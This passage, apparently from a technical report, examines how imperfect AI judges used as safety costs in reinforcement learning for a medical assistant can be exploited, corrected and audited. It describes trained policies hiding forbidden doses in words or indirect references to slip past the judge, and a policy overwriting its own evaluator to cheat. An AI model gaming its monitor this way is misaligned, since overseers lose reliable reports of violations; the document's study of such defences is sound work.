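Commercial judges are updated often, and an update can change the error rates the company used to set its limit. When Jev moved from version 1.13 to 1.14, Lee and colleagues ran the new version on all 4,324 of their labelled replies for $0.14. The two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of replies, depending on the dataset, and the number of confident misses on the main test fell from 30 to 29. Some of the disagreement may be chance, since *Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports that Jev changed 4 of 510 labels when given the same input twice.

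The original rule would have given the new version a confidence level of 0.86 instead of 0.93. Lee and colleagues kept 0.93 because the difference depended on one or two of the 100 calibration replies, and 0.93 still met the accuracy requirement.

Other updates have caused problems. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to models that mark essays. Every update changed how severely the model marked, and even within a model family, some made it stricter and others more lenient. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared old and new versions of three open models that scored research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient, and the new Gemma model was possibly stricter. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each one. The same model could still tell good from bad when it reviewed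 code, so a developer has to test an update on the task the judge will perform.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version of a judge with about 200 calls on known examples. If more than half of the scores fall on a single value, the developer should not use the new version. If the order of the examples changes more than it does when one version scores them twice, no conversion between old and new scores will work, and the developer has to keep the old version or score everything again. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, adjusting the scale is enough. A small test can underestimate the change. For example, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 examples and by 0.73 on a larger set.

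A provider may also change the model behind a judge without announcing it. The company would then see a different flag rate and might think the assistant had changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two explanations by having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled examples. The assistant can't affect these examples, so if their scores shift, the judge must have changed.

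Li's method detected a switch between two Gemini models in all 60 trials on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another when it used 200 examples and rescored one of them after every five new items. With 50 examples, scored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in 7% of trials on both datasets. Running an ordinary significance test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of the first dataset's trials in which nothing had changed, because each test is another chance to be wrong. Li's method keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 10% however often the developer checks.

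The company would need more than 200 examples, because its limit depends on rare false alarms. Suppose an update raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.5%. Among 200 permitted replies, the judge would raise three false alarms instead of two, which nobody would notice. But the true violation rate under a 2% flag limit would fall from 1.27% to 0.64%, and training would put correspondingly more pressure on permitted answers. The company should therefore run each new version on all of the roughly 5,900 replies its pharmacists have already labelled, which would cost about 20 cents at the price Lee and colleagues paid.

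### A schedule of checks

The company could combine these checks. Mahmoud and colleagues ran theirs every 25 updates. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar routine in which, every 20 updates, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade answers to prompts unlike those in training.

| When | What to check | What stops the run |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The judge's errors on labelled replies, by topic and by form of dose | False alarms use up most of the limit, or the judge usually passes a common form of dose |
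| Trial run of about 300 updates | The passed-harm rate under two reference judges | A significant rise under either judge, unless pharmacists find that the extra replies are harmless |
| Every 25 updates | The flag rate, the reference judges' rates and permitted answers by topic, all on fixed prompts | The reference judges find more doses while the flag rate holds steady or falls, or a topic loses its answers |
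| Every 100 updates, and after a steep rise in the multiplier | Pharmacists read passed replies, some chosen at random and some that a reference judge flagged | The same form of dose gets past the judge repeatedly |
| End of training | All of the above on several saved versions, and a search of the full log | No saved version passes |
| New version of the judge | All labelled replies again, then a new trial run | The error rates have changed enough to require a different limit |

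The extra check after a steep rise in the multiplier is meant to catch a late switch to writing doses in words. The company should examine several saved versions because the last one isn't always typical. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, which used GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on harm as the reward, the policy complied with 73% of HarmBench requests after 100 updates, 2% after 200 and 8% after 300.

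If the company switches to a different judge, it has to start again from the first row. For a new version of the same judge, Lee and colleagues keep the question, and they keep the confidence level if it still meets the accuracy requirement. A mid-run update is harder to handle because flag rates from before and after it aren't comparable. The company should ask the provider to keep the old version available until the run ends. If that isn't possible, the company should pause training, score the saved replies from the last few checks with the new version, and reset the limit before continuing.

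## Reducing the effect of judge errors on training

When one of these checks fails, the company has to change the limit, the cost, the judge or the length of the run. Which change helps depends on the kind of error. Arithmetic is enough to correct uniform errors, but it does almost nothing to correct errors on doses written in words.

### Backward and forward correction

If the company knows both of its judge's error rates and the errors are uniform, it can compensate by moving the flag limit from 2% to 2.58%. Han came close to testing this by correcting the overestimated refusal scores, which also reduced harm.

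The company could also correct each verdict. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed two ways to do this for rewards. The first, backward correction, replaces each verdict with a number whose average is the true value. For a yes-or-no cost c, the number is

corrected cost = (c − f) / (1 − m − f)

With a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a flagged reply counts as 0.99/0.79 ≈ 1.253 violations and a passed reply as −0.01/0.79 ≈ −0.0127. On average, a true violation then counts as 0.8 × 1.253 − 0.2 × 0.0127 ≈ 1, and a permitted reply as 0.01 × 1.253 − 0.99 × 0.0127 ≈ 0. The average over all replies therefore equals the true violation rate, so the company can leave its limit at 2%. This has the same effect as moving the flag limit to 2.58%, the flag rate at which the corrected average reaches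 2%.

Backward correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor. If 1 − m − f is 0.1, one flag counts as about ten violations, and a few flags raised by chance can dominate an update.

Forward correction avoids the division. It weights the updates so that on average they point in the same direction as updates from a judge without errors. For a cost, this can be done with a weight of 1 − f on flagged replies and −f on passed ones. With the company's judge, the weights are 0.99 and −0.01. The average weight is then 0.01 × 0.99 − 0.99 × 0.01 = 0 for a permitted reply and 0.8 × 0.99 − 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.79 for a violation. Training discourages violations less strongly than it would with a judge without errors, but on average it doesn't penalize permitted replies.

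These weights don't depend on the miss rate, so Cai and colleagues need only the false-alarm rate. In their tasks, this is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, which they call the false-negative rate. They estimated it during training by having a small language model recheck rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10% of the rejections was enough. The company would still need the miss rate to set its limit, because the average weight is only 0.79 times the violation rate.

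### How normalisation can cancel a correction

GRPO scales scores within each group, which cancelled the multiplier in Han's experiments and can also cancel a correction for the judge's errors. Suppose the judge flags two of eight replies, giving them a cost of 1 and the others a cost of 0. The average cost is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives normalised costs of 1.73 for the flagged replies and −0.58 for the rest. Backward correction multiplies the differences between the replies' costs by 1/0.79, but it also multiplies the standard deviation by 1/0.79, so the normalised costs are still 1.73 and −0.58.

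A correction therefore has to come after normalisation, as in Gupta and Joshi, or the normalisation itself has to change. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, change the normalisation. They correct the rewards, subtract the group's average, and then either skip the division or divide by an estimate of the spread of the true rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that normalising each group's noisy rewards and then averaging gives a different result from normalising the average rewards. A correction based on average error rates is thus only approximate when training divides by each group's own spread.

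The company needs to correct only the limit. Correcting each verdict as well would add little, because the multiplier already makes up for the factor of 0.79.

### Gains from correction

El Mansouri and colleagues tested backward correction on school arithmetic. They set aside 20% of the training problems, altered numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and counted each reward model's errors. One reward model accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. With this reward model, correction raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter policy from 52.5% to 59.2%. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 4.5 points for three other pairings of policy and reward model, and scores on two programming tests rose by 1.5 and 0.1 points.

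Some of these gains may be due to chance. With ordinary normalisation, the correction should in theory leave training unchanged, but accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. Differences between runs can therefore be as large as most of the reported gains.

The correction might also help for a reason unrelated to errors. When training subtracts the average and skips the division, the correction multiplies every reward difference by the same number, which strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty. Egashira and colleagues describe the method of Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate. This scaling could explain why a corrected policy trained with artificial noise reached 71.0%, while one trained without noise reached 65.7%.

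Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with forward correction and 20.4 without it when the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Sampling more answers doesn't replace correcting for the judge's errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the theory that noise only slows learning. It added errors to the rewards of two small models and increased the number of answers per problem. The resulting gap in accuracy persisted even with much more computation.

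### Errors that follow the model's own mistakes

The corrections assume that an error is equally likely on every reply of the same kind. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, violated this assumption by replacing half of the answers in a mathematical answer key with the model's own wrong answers. Even when given the true error rate, which developers would normally have to estimate, forward correction didn't reliably improve on uncorrected training. None of the five algorithms they tried came within 3 points of training on the correct key.

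The model finds such errors easily because it already tends to give the wrong answers. When every answer in the key was wrong in this way, its average reward during training was 149% higher than with the correct key.

The same happened with real errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7% to 12.1% more accurate than those trained on the originals. Models trained on the originals with forward correction were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than those trained on the corrected examples, and one did significantly worse with forward correction than without it.

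A correction can change how much a verdict counts but can't reverse it, since a flagged reply is always penalized more than a passed one. In the earlier example with two violations, where the judge misses 90% of doses written in words, the uniform correction lowers the flag limit from 2% to 1.6%. The policy then writes doses in words in 16% of its replies instead of 20%, which is still eight times the intended rate of 2%.

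### Margins for uncertain error rates

The company knows its judge's error rates only approximately. With 100 labelled violations, the miss rate could be anywhere from 13% to 29%. Suppose the false-alarm rate is between 0.8% and 1.2%. To keep true violations below 2% across these ranges, the company has to assume the highest miss rate and the lowest false-alarm rate, which lowers the flag limit from 2.58% to 2.2%. If the original estimates are correct, the true violation rate will be about 1.5%.

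This margin covers sampling error but not changes during training. If the assistant stops giving the permitted facts that the judge wrongly flags, the false-alarm rate can fall to zero, and the flag limit would have to be 1.4%. While the assistant still gives those facts, false alarms take up 1 percentage point of that 1.4%, so training allows only about 0.5% true violations. This stricter limit may itself lead the assistant to stop giving the permitted facts.

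A developer can also build the margin into the cost by changing how the cost model learns from examples labelled unsafe. Ordinary training uses the penalty −ln σ(C), where C is the predicted cost, so the penalty is small once C is well above zero. Li and colleagues use −ln σ(C − δ) instead, which keeps pushing the cost up until it is well above the margin δ. At a predicted cost of 1, the ordinary penalty is 0.31, and a margin of 2 raises it to 1.31. Their simulated robots stayed within their limit after this change.

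Gao and colleagues add a margin only near known dangers. Their algorithm stores unsafe situations a simulated robot has met and adds a cost to new situations that resemble them. It raises this added cost when it has been underestimating the true cost and lowers it when it has been overestimating. A version for the medical assistant could store doses that pharmacists have found and add a cost to similar replies. It would have to distinguish a dose for a particular child from a general fact about tablets, even though the two might look very similar.

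All these margins depend on some evidence of danger. If the judge gives every dose written in words a cost of zero, tightening the flag limit doesn't affect those replies. The cost model's margin applies only to examples people have labelled unsafe, and the memory contains nothing to compare new replies with until someone finds the first such dose.

### The highest cost from several judges

The company could run several judges and use the highest cost that any of them assigns. If one judge scores a wording too low, another may score it correctly, so the policy would have to find a wording that all of them score too low.

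The gain depends on how many errors the judges share. In the earlier example of three judges that all miss doses written in words, taking the highest cost lowers the miss rate only from 20% to just over 15%. The judges would still never flag a policy that writes all its doses in words.

In Lee and colleagues' tests, adding Llama-Guard-3 as a second judge would have halved Jev's confident misses. But the test replies didn't come from a policy trained against both judges. Such a policy might have produced more replies that both miss.

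False alarms also add up. If each of the three judges wrongly flags a different 1% of permitted replies, the combined false-alarm rate is about 3%. The company then can't meet a 2% flag limit and would have to allow a flag rate of about 4.6%.

A majority vote would raise fewer false alarms, but it would miss every violation that only one judge detects. When Yue and Vance trained models on the majority vote of five judges, the judges' shared false alarms still removed most of a category of permitted answers. Gupta and Joshi's method, which weights judges according to their correlated errors, beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but nobody had tested it in training.

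### A stronger judge

When errors depend on the reply, a better judge can remove the policy's incentive to produce replies that trigger them. Mahmoud and colleagues saw wrong credits grow with their weak judge but not with their strong one. Gupta and Joshi report similar results for programming. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, the best reward was 0.704 with a judge of 4 billion parameters and 0.871 with one of 30 billion. In another study, judges at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while those at least 92% accurate improved it.

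Beyond that, a more accurate judge can improve the policy surprisingly little. One checker was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points to the policy's accuracy. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Gupta and Joshi compared training on ordinary programming tests with training on stricter ones. The ordinary tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.20. Removing errors that the policy doesn't exploit may not change the result much.

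Sending only flagged replies to the stronger judge takes the least computation. In mathematics, a small model that rechecked the answers rejected by a rule-based checker added 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. The medical company would recheck only about 2% of its replies. But this corrects only false alarms, because the stronger judge would never see a dose that the first judge had passed.

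### Retraining the judge on misses

Once pharmacists have found doses in words that the judge passes, the company can pause the run and teach the judge to recognise them:

1. Collect the missed replies and write variations with other medicines, ages and wordings.
2. Add permitted replies that look similar, such as "some tablets can be halved along the line".
3. Train the judge on most of these examples and test it on the rest.
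4. Measure both error rates again, reset the flag limit, and resume from a saved version of the policy from before the doses spread.

The second step keeps the judge from learning that any mention of half a tablet breaks the rule. If the judge is a commercial model that the company can't retrain, the company can add the examples to the judge's instructions or train a small classifier to run alongside it.

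The best evidence for retraining comes from the experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which a judge of mathematical answers accepted empty ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the researchers searched for short texts that fooled the judge and trained it to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of wrong acceptances fell from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. Retraining also prevented all eight collapses previously seen on two datasets. But when the researchers searched again, they found new texts that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. The test covered only one pair of policy and judge, and the researchers found the weaknesses by searching the judge's outputs rather than by auditing a run.

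In the example with two violations, suppose retraining the judge cuts its miss rate for doses in words from 90% to 30%. The true violation rate then falls from 20% to 2.9% (0.02/0.7). But suppose the assistant can also refer to a dose indirectly, as in "the same as last time", which earns a reward of only 0.5 and which the judge misses 80% of the time. Before retraining, the policy had no reason to use indirect references, because doses in words earned more reward per violation the judge detected. After retraining, indirect references become the best option, and the true rate rises to 10% (0.02/0.2). The company therefore has to look for new blind spots each time it fixes one.

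Li and colleagues first train the cost model on existing comparisons, then fine-tune it with new feedback while the policy trains. This needs fewer new labels than learning the cost from scratch during the run.

Another method changes the learning signal without changing the judge. In a programming task where the policy could cheat by overwriting its own evaluator, researchers identified a pattern in its internal activity that accompanied the cheating. They then gave less credit to answers where the pattern was strong. Gupta and Joshi report that cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, while correct solutions rose only from 1.2% to 12.0%. The method requires access to the policy's internal activity and examples of the cheating.

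### Mixing in trusted labels

In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a correct one at regular intervals. The result depended on what the faulty verifier rewarded:

| Faulty verifier alone | Correct verifier every 10 steps | Correct verifier every 2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stops improving too early | Accuracy mostly recovers, but later than in normal training | Accuracy mostly recovers |
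| Accuracy collapses | Accuracy still collapses, slightly later | No collapse |

Accuracy collapsed when the verifier accepted every answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write fake code with an invented result, which interfered with solving the problem. A correct verdict every ten steps was too rare to counteract this.

Even where accuracy recovered, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so from that point the models learned only from the steps with the correct verifier. A dose in words can't become harmless this way, because the dose itself is the violation.

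The labels would take the medical company a long time to produce. A run of 300 updates with 256 replies each produces 76,800 replies. At half a minute per reply, checking every tenth update would take 64 hours (7,680 replies), and checking every second update would take 320 hours (38,400 replies).

In the example with two violations, even this might not be enough. If pharmacists label a random 10% of replies without error and the judge labels the rest, a dose written in words is flagged 19% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). The true violation rate under a 2% flag limit then falls from 20% to 10.5%. If pharmacists label half of the replies, the rate is still 3.6%.

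Choosing which replies to label is more efficient. Replies to prompts about a dose for a particular person contain 90% of the violations, and pharmacists could check all 3,840 of them in half the time it takes to check every tenth update. Gupta and Joshi report that, for models trained on their own majority answers, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. The company would still need to check a random sample of replies to the other prompts, because training would push the policy more strongly toward violations there.

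### Stopping early and staying close to the starting model

A developer can also end training before the policy has learned to exploit the judge, but it is hard to know when to stop. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the verifier accepted nearly every wrong answer after about 50 updates. Gupta and Joshi describe cases in which the true result diverged from the reward after about 250 updates with a logic checker and about 450 with a judge of mathematical answers. Stopping after a fixed number of updates is therefore no protection, and the company has to choose a saved version using its reference judges and its pharmacists' labels.

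A cost limit makes early stopping harder. In the example with two violations, the policy starts writing doses in words before the flag rate falls to 2%. Early versions exceed the limit with violations the judge flags and later ones with violations it misses, so there may be no version in between that meets the true limit.

A penalty on KL distance restrains training throughout the run. Rad and colleagues extended their model of training under uniform errors to include such a penalty. Without it, wrong answers either disappear or take over. With it, their share settles somewhere in between, and a stronger penalty keeps that share closer to the starting model's. The penalty therefore limits both the harm a bad judge can do and the improvement a good judge can bring. If the starting model already writes doses in words, the penalty helps preserve that behavior.

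In the earlier calculation for the two violations, a strong penalty prevented most of the switch to doses in words, but a weak one left the true violation rate at 20%, the same as with no penalty. In experiments with real models, Liu and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty didn't stop policies from exploiting their judges. Yue and Vance's models lost most of a category of permitted answers despite a penalty with a weight of 0.2. They used this penalty in every run, so we can't tell from their results how much it helped.

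Many training algorithms also clip updates, which limits how far one batch of replies can change the policy. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping raised accuracy under random noise by about 6 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments. Clipping makes noisy updates less erratic, but it doesn't change which replies the judge favours.

### Comparison of the remedies

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable errors during training. All seven used problems with checkable answers, such as arithmetic, logic and programming, so they don't show how well the defences work on written prohibitions. Han corrected refusal scores, which is closer to the company's task, but the correction addressed the level of the scores, not a blind spot.

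| Remedy | Error it was tested on | Main cost | Tested inside training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the limit or the level of the scores | Scores that are too high overall | Labels for both error rates | Yes, with limits on harm and refusals |
| Backward correction | Random errors and real reward models' errors | Labels for both error rates | Yes, on mathematics and programming |
| Forward correction | Wrongly rejected answers; failed on the model's own mistakes | Rechecking about 10% of rejections | Yes, on mathematics and database queries |
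| Margin in the cost model | Underestimated costs | Some lost reward | Yes, mainly on simulated robots |
| Several judges | Shared false alarms, which remained | One call per judge; more false alarms if the highest cost counts | Majority vote only, on factual questions |
| Stronger judge | Wrongly credited answers | More computation | Yes, on medical, scientific and programming tasks |
| Retrained judge | Short texts that fool the judge | Finding and labelling misses repeatedly | Yes, with one policy and judge |
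| Trusted labels | Rewarded words and near misses | Correct labels on 10% to 50% of updates | Yes, on arithmetic |
| Early stopping | Wrongly credited medical and scientific answers | Regular reference measurements; possibly an unmet limit | Only by comparing saved versions afterwards |
| KL penalty | Exploitable judges of general requests | Less improvement | Yes, but it didn't prevent exploitation |

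## Estimating the true violation rate

Whichever remedies the company uses, it must still estimate how often the finished assistant states a dose. Suppose the assistant generates 10,000 new replies and the judge flags 180 of them, or 1.8%. The pharmacists can't read all 10,000, so the company has to combine the judge's verdicts with a small number of human labels.

### Correcting the flag rate

The oldest method comes from medicine. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed how to estimate the share of people who have a disease from the results of an imperfect screening test. Their estimator is the earlier formula for the violation rate under a flag limit, with the observed flag rate in place of the limit:

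estimated v = (flag rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

With the error rates that the company measured before training (m = 20%, f = 1%), the estimate is 0.008/0.79, or 1.0%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this estimator to AI judges and add a confidence interval. The standard error is

√[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − v)² · f(1 − f)/n₀ + v² · m(1 − m)/n₁] / (1 − m − f)

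where F is the flag rate among n judged replies, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of permitted replies and violations that people have labelled. With 5,800 labelled permitted replies and 100 labelled violations, the standard error is 0.24 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues also add a few imaginary right and wrong verdicts to the counts, which keeps the interval reliable when labels are scarce but hardly changes this one.

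The interval accounts only for sampling error. The estimator assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new replies as on the labelled ones, although the share of violations may differ. If the assistant has learned to write most of its doses in words, the miss rate may have risen to 85%. At that miss rate, the same 180 flags imply a violation rate of 0.008/0.14, or 5.7%, far outside the interval.

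| Of 10,000 replies | Miss rate still 20% | Miss rate now 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and break the rule | 81 | 86 |
| Flagged, but keep the rule | 99 | 94 |
| Passed, but break the rule | 20 | 486 |
| True violation rate | 1.0% | 5.7% |

The two cases differ mainly in the replies that passed. The flagged replies are almost the same, so pharmacists who reviewed every one of them would notice nothing unusual.

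### Labelling replies that passed

If the miss rate is 85%, about 5% of the passed replies contain a dose, and pharmacists who label 300 of them at random will find about 15. If it is still 20%, they will probably find one or none. Either way, the company doesn't have to assume a miss rate. It can add up the violations in the two groups:

v = share flagged × violations among flagged + share passed × violations among passed

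Suppose the pharmacists label all 180 flagged replies and find 86 violations, then find 15 more among 300 passed replies. The estimate is

0.018 × 86/180 + 0.982 × 15/300 = 0.9% + 4.9% = 5.8%

The 95% interval runs from about 3.9% to 8.8%. The calculation assumes only that the labelled replies are a random sample of each group and that the labels are correct. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the same sum for a labelled random sample of all replies. They show that, in large samples, no estimate can be more precise without further assumptions about the judge.

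### Prediction-powered inference

A more general method starts from the judge's average and corrects it with the average difference between human and judge. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. For the company, the estimate is

estimated v = flag rate + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on labelled replies

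with violations and flags both counted as 1. Suppose the pharmacists label 300 replies drawn at random from everything the assistant wrote. They find 15 violations that the judge passed and 3 permitted replies that it flagged. The average difference is (15 − 3)/300, or 4 points, so the estimate is 1.8% + 4% = 5.8%. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 · √(variance of the differences / 300 + variance of the verdicts / 10,000)

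or about 3.1% to 8.5%.

This method makes no assumption about the judge's accuracy. In its basic form, it requires the labelled replies to come from the same distribution as the rest, which here means the same policy and mix of prompts. If the company used labelled replies from before training, when 1% broke the rule, the average difference would be −0.8 points and the estimate would be 1.0% again.

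A weak judge can also make the estimate less precise than human labels alone. If the judge caught 3 of the violations in the 300 replies, the pharmacists have found 18 in total. Their labels alone give 6.0% ± 2.7 points, a slightly narrower interval than the prediction-powered one. The judge wouldn't have helped before training either. It disagreed with the pharmacists on about 1.2% of replies when only 1% were violations, so the differences between its labels and theirs varied more than their labels did.

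Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight, λ:

estimated v = average human label + λ · (flag rate on unlabelled replies − flag rate on labelled replies)

At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the judge is biased, so the company can choose the weight that gives the narrowest interval. For its judge before training, the best weight is about 0.45. To estimate a 1% violation rate to within half a percentage point, the company would then need about 1,000 human labels, compared with 1,500 without the judge. With a miss rate of 85%, the judge would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 6%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for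 planning such samples, which reduce to the ordinary ones when the judge is uninformative.

For yes-or-no verdicts, Chen and colleagues prove that the best-weighted version and the sum over passed and flagged replies are equivalent in large samples. They compared the methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each test had 414 to 494 comparisons, and the methods used human labels for a tenth of them.

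| Estimator | What must match between labelled and unlabelled items | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | The judge's two error rates | 76–96 points |
| Prediction-powered, unweighted | The average difference between human and judge | 35–44 points |
| Sum over the judge's two verdicts, or best-weighted version | The share of true positives within each verdict | 27–30 points |

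The Rogan–Gladen intervals are so wide because the estimator divides by Youden's index, which was only 0.14 to 0.46 for these judges. Judges this weak seem to have added nothing even in the case of the narrowest intervals, since about 45 human labels alone would give a width of about 25 points by the standard formula.

### Restricting the error rates to plausible ranges

With few labels, the estimated error rates can take implausible values. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, limit them with a method called constrained maximum likelihood. Ordinary maximum likelihood looks for the values of v, m and f that make the observed counts most probable. Each human-labelled reply falls into one of four groups:

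- a violation that the judge flags, with probability v(1 − m)
- a violation that it misses, with probability vm
- a false alarm, with probability (1 − v)f
- a permitted reply that it passes, with probability (1 − v)(1 − f)

The unlabelled replies contribute only the number flagged and the number passed. Shen and colleagues also require m and f to lie within ranges calculated from the labelled replies. These ranges are 75% credible intervals, which narrow as labels accumulate.

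In one test, they estimated how often the model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe replies, using Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. The mean squared error was about 9% lower than with the best existing methods, roughly the gain from 10% more labels. With few labels, it was more than 30% lower when they also grouped the replies by the judge's confidence and estimated each group separately.

The drawback is that if the ranges exclude the true error rates, the estimate will be biased no matter how much data the company collects. As before, the false-alarm rate f matters most. At a violation rate of 1%, a one-point error in f shifts the estimate 99 times as much as a one-point error in m.

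A large change in the miss rate can still make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the company uses its ranges from before training, 13% to 29% for m and 0.8% to 1.2% for f, and adds 300 labelled replies from the trained assistant. These include 18 violations, 15 of which the judge missed. The best-fitting violation rate within those ranges is about 1.7%, because the 10,000 verdicts outweigh the 300 labels. The company would conclude that it had met its limit when the true rate was 5.7%. Shen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the ranges from labelled replies by the model they are evaluating.

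### Calibration from another model

Calibration data are human-labelled replies used to measure a judge's errors. Rogan–Gladen can reuse them without new labels as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues cite this as an advantage over prediction-powered inference. In their simulation, the calibration and evaluation datasets had different shares of correct answers but the same judge error rates, and only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased.

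Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when a judge's errors differ between models. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, had a Youden's index of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Points | 95% interval |
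|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction gave the wrong model a large lead and was less accurate than no correction. A second judge produced the same reversal. Only the prediction-powered estimate, which used separate labels for each model, put Gemma ahead, and that estimate was still too high. The company would risk a similar error if it used one set of error rates to compare the assistant before and after training.

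Fiedler recommends measuring Youden's index separately for each model and sharing calibration only if the difference is close to zero. This requires labels from every model, so it gives up much of the intended saving in labels, and the shared calibration can still give wrong results. On mathematics questions, the difference in the index was compatible with zero for both judges. The models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction produced gaps of 5.7 and 8.9 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

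A more direct check compares the old calibration's predictions with a few new labels. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, label a small sample from each new policy and test whether the average difference between label and prediction is zero. If it isn't, they recalibrate or decline to report a level. Their calibration carried over to three policies, but its predictions for a deliberately unhelpful one were 0.31 too high on average. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test works with human labels.

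The company's old calibration gives a flagged reply a 45% chance of breaking the rule and a passed reply a 0.2% chance. The company would therefore expect 3 violations in 300 random replies, but the pharmacists find 18, far too many to be due to chance.

### Correcting a judge that flags too much

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) used Rogan–Gladen to correct a judge with the opposite fault. It gave eight models 30 computer-security tasks that an agent could complete only by crossing a stated boundary, so an agent that submitted the secret code had certainly crossed it. The judge read the other runs to find violations that hadn't produced a code.

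One expert then labelled 100 of those other runs, 50 that the judge had flagged and 50 it had passed, without seeing its verdicts. The expert found violations in 36 of the flagged runs and none of the passed runs. Because the judge had flagged far fewer than half of all such runs, Caldwell and colleagues weighted the two groups back to their true proportions. This gave a false-alarm rate of 9.5% and a miss rate of zero. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated violation rate of Claude Opus 4.8 from 30.0% to 22.6%.

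An older set of 100 labelled runs gave a false-alarm rate of 34.6% for the judge. Most of those false alarms were on runs that some human annotators had also considered violations. For six of the eight models, the judge flagged fewer than 34.6% of the runs it read, so a correction based on the older set would have given them negative violation rates. The newer audit also has weaknesses, because it relies on one expert and because finding no violations in 50 runs the judge had passed is still compatible with almost 6% of such runs containing one.

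In Ravikumar's audit of recommended film titles, the judge flagged between 0.6% and 2.7% of four models' recommendations as missing from the catalogue. After a Rogan–Gladen correction, three of the four rates were negative. Ravikumar attributes this to having labels for only three non-existent films. But the corrected rate turns negative when the flag rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate, which comes from the existing films. The judge had wrongly rejected one of about 40 existing films, or about 2.5%, and that single error was enough to make the three lower rates negative. Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main finding.

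The company's labels could fail in the same way. If the company had labelled only 100 permitted replies and the judge had wrongly flagged two, the estimated false-alarm rate would be 2%, and a flag rate of 1.8% would give a negative estimate of the violation rate. Rounding that estimate up to zero would hide the problem, which is that 100 labels are too few to measure a rate this low.

### Where to spend human labels

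The company should use most of its labels on the trained assistant's replies that the judge passed. For a fixed number of labels, the estimate is most precise when each group's number of labels is proportional to its share of all replies times the standard deviation of the labels within it (Neyman allocation). If the miss rate is 85%, this product is 0.982 × 0.217 = 0.213 for passed replies and 0.018 × 0.5 = 0.009 for flagged ones, so 288 out of 300 labels should go to passed replies. An even split would widen the margin of error from ±2.5 to ±3.4 percentage points. If the miss rate were still 20%, the best division would be 250 passed replies and 50 flagged ones. The company doesn't know the miss rate, so it can label a small first batch and use the results to divide the remaining labels.

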